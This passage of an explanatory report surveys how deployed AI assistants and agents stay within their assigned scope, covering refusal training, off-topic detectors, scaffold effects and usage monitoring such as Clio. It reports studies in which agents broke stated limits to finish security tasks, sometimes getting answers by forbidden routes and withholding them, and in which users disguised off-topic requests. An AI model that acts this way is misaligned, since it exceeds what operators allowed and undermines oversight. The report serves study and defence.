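The last column matters most for a public product. A shop can train its assistant to refuse every kind of off-topic request its staff can think of, but customers will make other kinds. Fine-tuning looks nearly perfect on the familiar kinds alone. In a companion experiment with a different scope, the fine-tuned model refused 95 per cent of the familiar kinds but only 28 per cent of the new ones, which was worse than the 42 per cent for the system prompt alone. Results also varied more between tasks than the averages suggest.

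Fine-tuning worked considerably better with more varied training examples. The amount of data mattered less, and some methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues could even limit a model to summarising news, so that it refused to summarise anything else.

Circuit Breakers did well on new kinds of request, but a shop assistant trained this way could give customers nonsense. When asked for a letter to the user's younger self, a model with this training produced a string of repeated words, mostly "TV". The method is also hard to tune, and small changes in the length of training could alter the results drastically. Both Circuit Breakers and the probe need access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a hosted model can't add them itself.

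In an earlier version of the paper, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) also tried several ways of prompting the narrowed models to go beyond their limits. The system prompt and fine-tuning worked poorly against these attempts. Circuit Breakers and the probe worked better, although the probe also tended to reject legitimate requests. The researchers concluded that "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

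Their conclusion that a system prompt is inadequate fits small models of that period, but it fits Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less well, since both kept to their assigned purposes in OffTopicEval with only a system prompt. The two studies used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that difference alone to explain. A strong model that follows instructions well may be easier to keep to a narrow purpose than a weak one with special training, even though the strong model can do far more if the instructions fail.

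### Checking messages before they reach the model

A shop that rents its model can still place a separate detector in front of it. The detector compares each customer's message with the system prompt and blocks messages outside the purpose described there. The shop needs the detector on the first day, before there are any real messages for training.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic. They trained two small classifiers on part of this collection. One, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the message together. The other, a bi-encoder, processes them separately before comparing them.

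Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of off-topic messages that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On 17,201 invented examples that the classifiers had not seen, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 |
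| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Simple measure of similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The cross-encoder missed about one in a hundred off-topic messages and wrongly flagged about one in a hundred legitimate ones. False alarms would make up a larger share of its flags in real traffic than in the test, because most real messages are legitimate.

The detectors did less well on messages from other sources. Chua and colleagues tested them on three collections of harmful requests, all of which should count as off-topic for a narrow assistant. The cross-encoder caught between 74 and 83 per cent of them and the bi-encoder between 86 and 99 per cent. The cross-encoder had done best on the invented messages but did worse than the bi-encoder on these, which suggests that it had partly learned how GPT-4o writes, and real customers write differently from both sets of messages.

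Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used detectors of this kind internally since September 2024, but the error rates Chua and colleagues published come from test sets. They tested the method mainly on single messages in English and expected it to work best for assistants with a well-defined job. *Fence* (2026) takes a similar approach with small language models, checks the assistant's answers as well as the user's messages, and reports better results than with simple prompts.

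For the shop, one advantage of a detector is that it doesn't depend on the main model refusing. It would have a fair chance of stopping the customer who connected the assistant to her laptop, whether she or her script typed the messages, because sorting files has little to do with returns. But she could disguise the messages, and a detector with a recall of 0.99 on ordinary messages may do much worse on disguised ones.

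### Requests that are half in scope

An exam question about virology is clearly outside the purpose of a bank's assistant, but customers often make requests that are harder to classify. For example, a customer might ask a shop's assistant whether a pair of running shoes is in stock and whether it will help her bad knee. The assistant should answer only the question about stock.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6 per cent involved more than one of the company's rules. Chatbots were about three times as likely to get these wrong. The researchers then invented 30 companies, wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules, and tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 on them. For each request, they decided in advance what a good answer had to include and leave out.

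GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, 15.89 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.33 per cent. The worst model failed on 49.33 per cent of requests. When the researchers split the requests so that each tested only one rule, the five models tested this way had error rates of just 2.42 to 4.15 per cent. Newer models therefore handle a single clear rule well but still make far more errors when several rules apply to the same request.

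These error rates don't measure how often assistants left their scope, because they also count cases where the assistant helped too little. Liu and colleagues also tried 90 such requests on three public chatbots run by cities and judged 44 of the answers wrong. They had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so ordinary residents presumably get wrong answers less often.

Results like these suggest that part of the difficulty is an unclear scope. If a shop has never decided how its assistant should handle questions about knees, the model has no rule to follow when a customer asks one.

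### Agents under pressure to finish a task

An agent with tools can take unauthorised actions, whereas a chatbot that leaves its scope only produces unauthorised text. The agent may have a reason to take such an action if it would complete its task.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems stay within their assigned limits. It is separate from the cultural-norms benchmark of the same name. Such agents work under an agreement with the system's owner about what they may touch. The researchers built 30 tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the stated limits, and the right response was to stop and report failure.

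Each of eight models attempted every task three times without limits, to see what it could do, and six times with limits. A model could finish a task under the limits only by breaking them, which happened in 227 of the 1,440 restricted runs. An AI judge read the records of the remaining runs and found 331 more in which the model had broken the limits but had not submitted the answer. A test that checked only finished work would have missed these violations. In 46 of them, the model had obtained the answer by a forbidden route and then withheld it.

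By this count the agents broke their limits in 39 per cent of the restricted runs. The models differed widely:

| Model | Tasks completed without limits | Restricted runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Trinity's good record may be partly due to limited ability, because an agent can't take a forbidden route it fails to find. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative. Opus was the more capable of the two and stayed within its limits about twice as often, so more capable models are not necessarily less restrained.

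The judge was somewhat too strict. A human expert checked 50 runs it had flagged and agreed that 36 were violations. The expert also checked 50 runs it had cleared and found no violations. After correcting for this, Caldwell and colleagues estimated that the models' rates of staying within the limits ranged from 38.1 to 95.6 per cent. The correction did not change the models' ranking.

Writing the limits as a formal document with headings instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. A shop would probably gain little by rewriting a polite request to its agent as a stern policy.

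These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work, since most real tasks can be finished without breaking any rules. The tasks also looked like a well-known type of hacking competition, and an agent that took them for a game may have behaved differently than it would with a client. *AgentBoundary* (2026) presents near-identical tasks in which a few facts decide whether an action is allowed, so an agent fails if it refuses whenever something looks risky or if it never refuses.

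### From test scores to real users

The test designers chose how often users would leave the scope and how hard they would try. OffTopicEval gives plain and disguised off-topic requests equal weight. If only one in 20 off-topic requests in a real shop were disguised, GPT-5 would refuse 96.6 per cent of off-topic requests instead of 80.9 per cent, and Llama-3.3 would refuse 66.5 per cent instead of 37.0 per cent. The true mix has to come from records of use, because it can't be worked out from a benchmark.

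Repeated attempts, however, raise a user's chance of getting through. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95 per cent of disguised requests. If every new attempt had the same independent 5 per cent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would get through about 40 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a model may refuse some requests however the user phrases them. But a public product has many users, and those who find a method that works can share it with others.

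It is also unclear whether a model that answers harmless off-topic questions is more likely to do something dangerous. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control", and they treat such answers as a sign that other safeguards could fail too. This is plausible for safeguards that exist only in the system prompt. If a shop's system prompt includes both "discuss only orders" and "never reveal another customer's address", a model that ignores one instruction may well ignore the other.

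A model that strays from its assigned purpose may still refuse dangerous requests, because developers train models to refuse some of these whatever the system prompt contains. A bank's chatbot, for example, may explain virology to a customer but decline to help make a virus more dangerous. Experiments by Yunis and colleagues suggest a similar difference. Circuit Breakers was much less effective at keeping models on-topic than it had been in its original role of blocking dangerous requests, perhaps because the line between safe and unsafe requests is simpler than the line between on-topic and off-topic ones.

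None of these studies tested the same assistants on both harmless off-topic requests and dangerous ones, so they can't show whether the assistants that fail on one kind also fail on the other. Until a study does this, an assistant's answers to astronomy questions are good evidence that it doesn't reliably stay within its scope, but weak evidence that it would also fail on dangerous requests.

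## How much tools and scaffolds add to a released model

After a developer releases a model, other people can build new software around it without changing its weights. Developers test their models before release with the scaffolds they have at the time. Those tests remain a fair guide to what the model can do in other people's products if better scaffolds add little, but they can miss abilities that appear later if better scaffolds add a lot.

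### How the loop loosens each limit

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the harness's work in an agent's loop into three procedures. *C* builds the model's input text, *U* carries out the action the model writes and records the result, and *T* determines when the loop stops.

Suppose the shop uses such a loop to build an agent that deals with complaints overnight. Each step can loosen one of the four limits on the agent's setting:

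| Step | In the shop's agent | Limit it loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A task arrives | A timer or another program starts the agent, where a signed-in customer used to start every exchange | Users |
| *C* builds the prompt | The prompt includes whatever the tools returned on earlier turns, such as a courier's web page or a stranger's email | Inputs |
| The model writes a tool call and *U* runs it | The agent can do anything that the connected tools can do | Permitted actions |
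| *U* records the result, and the loop repeats unless *T* stops it | The agent keeps going until no complaints remain | Running time |

The shop can restore limits in the same places. For example, it can make *U* reject refunds above 50 euros or make *T* stop the agent after 20 turns.

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent runs a model in a loop using about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, a command line. Researchers often test such scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate scaffold.

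### Compute-equivalent gain

Scaffolds and tools help with different tasks, which makes their benefits hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Say a model with training compute *C* reaches a certain score once it has the enhancement, and a plain model would need training compute *C′* to reach that score. Then:

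Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain on those benchmarks as equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The further training took only about 0.1 per cent of the compute of Toolformer's original training. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute, which supports only an estimate of more than sevenfold.

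Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The one-time cost was typically under 1 per cent of the original training compute, but several enhancements made each use of the model much more expensive:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Above 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
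| Asking the model to think step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other researchers' published results and were not highly confident in any single one. The figures describe models from 2023 or earlier, many of which had not been trained to use tools. Developers now train models to use tools and reason step by step before releasing them, so an outsider who adds these abilities to a current model will probably gain less.

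### Changing only the scaffold

Poetiq, an outside company, improved the performance of a model already on sale by writing a scaffold that has the model check and refine its answers. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent by itself, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). With Poetiq's scaffold it scored 54 per cent, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The best commercial model without such help, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. Poetiq's system cost $30 per puzzle, against $2.20 for Opus 4.5, so part of its lead may come from spending more on each answer.

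*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a simple loop, and the other two separated planning from acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

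On the harder questions, the strongest of Anthropic's models gained the most from elaborate scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Tools may explain part of the gap between the elaborate scaffolds and the simple loop, which had a somewhat different set.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a small test on work like the shop's. Acting as a retailer's customer-service agent, GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another. But it attempted each task only once in each scaffold, and a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so chance may explain some of the difference.

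Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much of such differences is due to chance. They ran seven models in three programming harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent), then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat run typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13 per cent, while swapping the model changed 26 per cent.

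On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code scored 0.2 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, probably because it did not resume replies that had hit a length limit. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another model on the 45 hardest tasks. Costs varied more than success rates, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

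Two other comparisons found small differences. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses with METR's generic ones. It found that the companies' harnesses had no clear advantage in how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points.

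But some gaps between scaffolds are too large to be chance. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time in Claude Code and 69.8 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming test on which GPT-5 scored 46 per cent in a specialised scaffold and 12 per cent in a general one.

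Some of these gaps may come from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A bad scaffold can therefore hide most of what a model can do, but two competent programming scaffolds usually give similar results.

Comparisons of this kind also tend to give every harness similar powers. Liu and Han let the agents use the web in early runs, and the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Swapping one coding harness for another had made little difference, but web access changed how the agents approached most of their tasks.

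### Why a higher score need not mean more autonomy or harm

Most benchmark tasks are ones that a program can check. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that the research group Epoch AI had collected from runs of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected much of the code that passed the automatic tests. A scaffold that raises the pass rate may therefore add less useful work than the score suggests. Davidson and colleagues, who measure compute-equivalent gain, warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training would. Extra training tends to help with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with a few kinds of task.

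Some scaffolds raise scores by limiting what the model can do. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an automatic search produced a harness that gave a small model a fixed plan and fewer tools, and stopped it from repeating itself. The small model then matched a large one at 8 per cent of the cost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent. For a shop whose agent only handles returns, limiting the agent to that task may be the cheapest way to get good results.

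The shop's refund tool adds nothing to the model's score on any programming benchmark, but it lets the agent give away the shop's money. How much an agent can do unsupervised depends on its permissions as well as its ability, and benchmarks don't measure which permissions an operator will grant.

### Whether the same model is as safe in another harness

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, examined the steps agents took to reach an answer. They wrote 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and online shopping. The requests were harmless, but each task had rules about which tools and records the agents could use and what information they could pass on. The researchers also planted plausible but wrong records. They logged every action and compared the logs with the rules. The agents never saw the audit rules, so a violation could be a misjudgement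 rather than disobedience.

They ran three models both in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants, and in a harness from the model's own developer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Model | Change of harness | Staying within the rules | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw → Claude Code | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw → Claude Code | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
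| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw → Codex | 0.53 → 0.34 | 0.66 → 0.76 |

All three models completed more of their tasks in their developer's harness. The two Claude models also broke fewer rules there, but GPT-5.4 broke more, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the much larger number of actions it took in Codex. The most common failure was using a reasonable tool on the wrong record, as if the shop's agent had looked up another customer's order. Dividing work among several agents lowered the score for using tools within the rules, from 0.91 for single agents to 0.64 for teams.

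*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller average effects. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models to questions that test for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and poor judgement about what to refuse. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point compared with asking the model directly. The third, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The splitting often removed the multiple-choice options, so much of that drop may reflect a change in the question rather than in the model's behaviour.

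The averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the scaffold that split questions up lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These scaffolds offered at most a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so the models had little opportunity to do anything harmful. The harness audit gave agents tools and records they could misuse. A scaffold may affect what a model does with tools more than what it says, though neither study compared these effects directly.

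### Gains that do not come from the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that rules for AI rely too heavily on testing the model, because people can improve a system without improving the model itself. They use "inference gain" for the benefit of more computing at run time. One such technique helped a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. "Systems gain" comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.

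Asset gain comes from things a developer's testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues think this gain could be significant but say it is very hard to estimate, since only the few organisations that hold such assets could measure it.

They argue that developers cannot foresee every scaffold, mainly because building even a complicated one takes far less expertise and computing than training a leading model. Once someone publishes the recipe, anyone can copy it. Two other studies support this. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search that takes a few hours. On a test of command-line work, it found scaffolds that did better than a leading hand-built one. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested by 4 to 23 percentage points, with no further adjustment.

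Models cannot yet dependably improve their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise their own harnesses for unfamiliar games. Scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and revisions did not reliably carry over to new games.

Goemans and colleagues concede that most products built on leading models do not push the limits of what AI can do. They consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. The programming results also support this objection, since changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. With mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold, moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8 to 76.8 per cent.

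They reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as widely available systems improve, even if the best systems get no better. They want controls on products, companies and cloud services as well as tests of the model. Their reply only partly answers the objection, because it concerns how many people can reach a given ability, not how far a scaffold can take a model beyond what its developer saw in testing. Poetiq's 23-point improvement is better evidence of the latter, although it was measured on puzzles.

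### What a test before release can establish

A test before release establishes a minimum for what a model can do, because it covers only the scaffolds that the testers tried. Testing in several competent scaffolds makes that minimum more informative. DeepSeek did this with one of its models and reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that performance held up across them. A developer that does the same can expect another ordinary scaffold to usually add a few points to the model's score, at least in programming.

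An unusual scaffold could still add much more. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability and plans to add safeguards if it scores 50 per cent. If the scores matched Gemini 3 Pro's puzzle results, the model would score 31 per cent and be released without those safeguards, and an outsider's scaffold could then raise its score to 54 per cent. To allow for such gains, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers start protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing models again when new techniques appear, and asking what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get out of the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and also note that better scaffolding can call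 for new safeguards even when the model has not changed.

A buffer is less useful against the failures in the harness audit. Moving to the developer's own harness made the Claude models more careful and GPT-5.4 less careful, so a developer can't rely on a buffer to cover the next change of harness. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. But a developer can't test an agent that a shop hasn't built yet, so the shop would have to test the agent itself, and retest it whenever it adds a tool.

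## How developers monitor what their systems are used for

Tests before release cover only the requests that their designers thought of. A developer has to examine its traffic to learn what people ask for in practice, and a popular product can receive millions of messages a day. No staff could read that much, and many users would object to staff reading their conversations. Some developers therefore have a language model read a sample of the conversations and report only the totals.

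### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built to do this for Claude. It works in five steps:

1. Clio draws a sample of conversations.
2. A model answers a question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
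4. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Clio sorts the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio can find unexpected uses because nobody has to define the categories beforehand. Web and mobile app development made up over 10 per cent of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Smaller groups of users asked Claude to interpret their dreams or run a fantasy role-playing game.

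Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent expected from random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and sorting them into broad categories is easier than deciding whether a question about a shrinking jacket is within a shop's scope. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a shop could afford to use the method on its own traffic.

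Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model omits private details when it summarises conversations and again when it describes groups of them. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. In these searches, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. One search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. It then ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done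 so, because it expected to find uses that its testers had missed.

### How the mix of uses has changed

Anthropic publishes figures from this kind of analysis in its Economic Index. In the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February with data from November. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its consumer service, fell from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations, so use became more varied. Coursework fell and personal use rose.

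In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts. Their classifier sorted individual messages into 24 topics, reading up to ten earlier messages for context. Unlike Clio's topics, these were chosen in advance. The researchers never saw these messages. They checked the classifier against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

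Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together accounted for nearly 80 per cent of use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up about 28 per cent, while programming made up only about 4 per cent.

OpenAI has continued the work in a regularly updated dataset called Signals. The October 2026 version, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported that practical advice now leads with 28.1 per cent. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, gave the change in work use, which appears here beside the other records:

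| Record | Period | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Work: 47% → under 30% | Non-work: 53% → over 70% |
| ChatGPT, Signals | July 2024 to September 2026 | Work: 51.6% → 32.2% | Non-work: 48.4% → 67.8% |
| Claude.ai, Economic Index | November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework: 19% → 12% | Personal: 35% → 42% |

Both ChatGPT records show the share of use for work declining, but the share in Signals for September 2026 is higher than the one Chatterji and colleagues found more than a year earlier. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, noticed a similar mismatch for information-seeking, which has risen less in the new data than in the old. Trends within one record are therefore better evidence than comparisons between the two.

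The choice of users matters just as much. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that 61.1 per cent of Australian conversations in WildChat concerned work, compared with 37.3 per cent in OpenAI's global data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the split between work and other uses had barely changed since mid-2024 in every country except Brazil. OpenAI's global figures shifted by almost 20 percentage points over the same period.

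### New habits or new users

The cause of this deployment drift affects what a developer should expect next. If people ask for more kinds of help the longer they use a product, even a fixed set of customers will use a shop's assistant for more things over time. If the drift comes from new customers, the shop can learn more by looking at who is signing up.

Work messages to ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold in the year to mid-2025, but their share of all messages fell because other messages grew eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time, rather than from newcomers with different interests.

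OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. The task count is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. The release also reports that users have become more varied in language and region.

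Claude's usage data better fits the explanation that newcomers increased personal use. Personal matters made up 38 per cent of conversations for people who had joined a year earlier, compared with 44 per cent for the newest users. Anthropic attributes part of the rise to casual users who joined around February. It also warns that early adopters may always have differed from later users, and that those who disliked Claude have left and so are missing from the data.

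Two other causes have little to do with users' interests. Schools in some countries were on holiday during the February sample. Coursework fell by seven percentage points and personal use rose by seven, so work stayed at about 46 per cent. Programmers were also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which looks like a decline in coding to anyone who monitors only the chat service.

Developers also change the mix of uses when they release new features. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media reached 7.8 per cent of messages after the company released a new image generator in April.

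The ChatGPT figures make it likely that people use a general assistant for more things as they get used to it. They are poor evidence that people do the same with narrow products, because ChatGPT never had a narrow purpose. To find out whether its own assistant has stayed narrow, a shop has to compare the assistant's traffic with its intended purpose.

### Measuring drift

Suppose that in March 70 per cent of messages to the shop's assistant concern orders, 25 per cent concern returns and 5 per cent concern anything else. By September the shares are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Let *p* be a category's old share and *q* its new one. A simple measure of drift is half the sum of the absolute changes:

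D = ½ Σ |q − p|

D = ½ (|0.50 − 0.70| + |0.20 − 0.25| + |0.30 − 0.05|) = ½ (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the old and new traffic have no category in common. A value of 0.25 means a quarter of the September messages would have to change category to restore the March mix. The halving prevents double counting, since every point one category gains is lost by another.

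On the three categories in the Economic Index, Claude.ai's drift from November to February was 0.07, less than its drift from an ordinary Friday to the following Saturday. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report. In the latest edition, from June, personal use rises from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, which alone gives a drift of nearly 0.15. Conversations about US taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The shop should therefore compare September with the previous September, or at least compare the same days of the week.

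A high drift value doesn't necessarily mean that use has moved out of scope. If customers return their Christmas presents in January and the mix becomes 45 per cent orders, 50 per cent returns and 5 per cent other, the drift is again 0.25, though the assistant is still doing what the shop built it for. Conversely, if the "other" messages change from questions about opening hours to requests for Python scripts but stay at 5 per cent, the drift is zero even though these requests are out of scope. It would help the shop to track the out-of-scope share separately and split "other" into smaller categories.

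Smaller categories need larger samples. Two random samples of 1,000 messages from the shop's unchanged March traffic would typically differ by about 0.02 through chance alone, and two samples of 100 would differ by about 0.06.

The classifier can also create apparent drift. If a developer upgrades the model that sorts the messages, or rewords the question it gives that model, the shares may move even though users have changed nothing. Anthropic (2026) describes a related problem from a project in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could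 read that traffic. If the developer has kept a stored sample of messages, running the old and new classifiers on it would reveal a false shift.

### Finding single messages

Measuring a share is much easier than identifying the messages behind it. Take an invented service with a million messages a day, of which 1 per cent are out of scope. Its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. One day's results would be:

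| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about a third of the alarms (9,500 of 29,300) are correct. The detector's error rates are similar to those of off-topic detectors in tests, but legitimate messages outnumber out-of-scope ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on legitimate messages produces more false alarms than correct ones. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm, the service needs about 30 people working full days to check them all.

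When the behaviour is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If only 100 of the million messages were dangerous, the same detector would catch 95 of them and raise almost 20,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 210 would be correct. Cutting false alarms helps more than catching a few extra cases. In the original example, if the detector wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless messages instead of 2 per cent, 83 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

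A second detector could recheck the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 9,025 true alarms and 396 false ones. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to examine Anthropic's own safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers flagged certain kinds of harmless conversation, including advice on CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A second detector might well flag the same kinds of conversation.

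They also found kinds of conversation that the classifiers often missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 31 per cent of a group of role-play conversations without limits on sensitive themes. They compared the classifiers with another model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was, so they would not have noticed mistakes that the ratings and the classifiers shared.

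A detector that is too unreliable for acting on single messages can still measure drift. If *f* is the share of messages flagged, the true out-of-scope share *s* follows from the two error rates:

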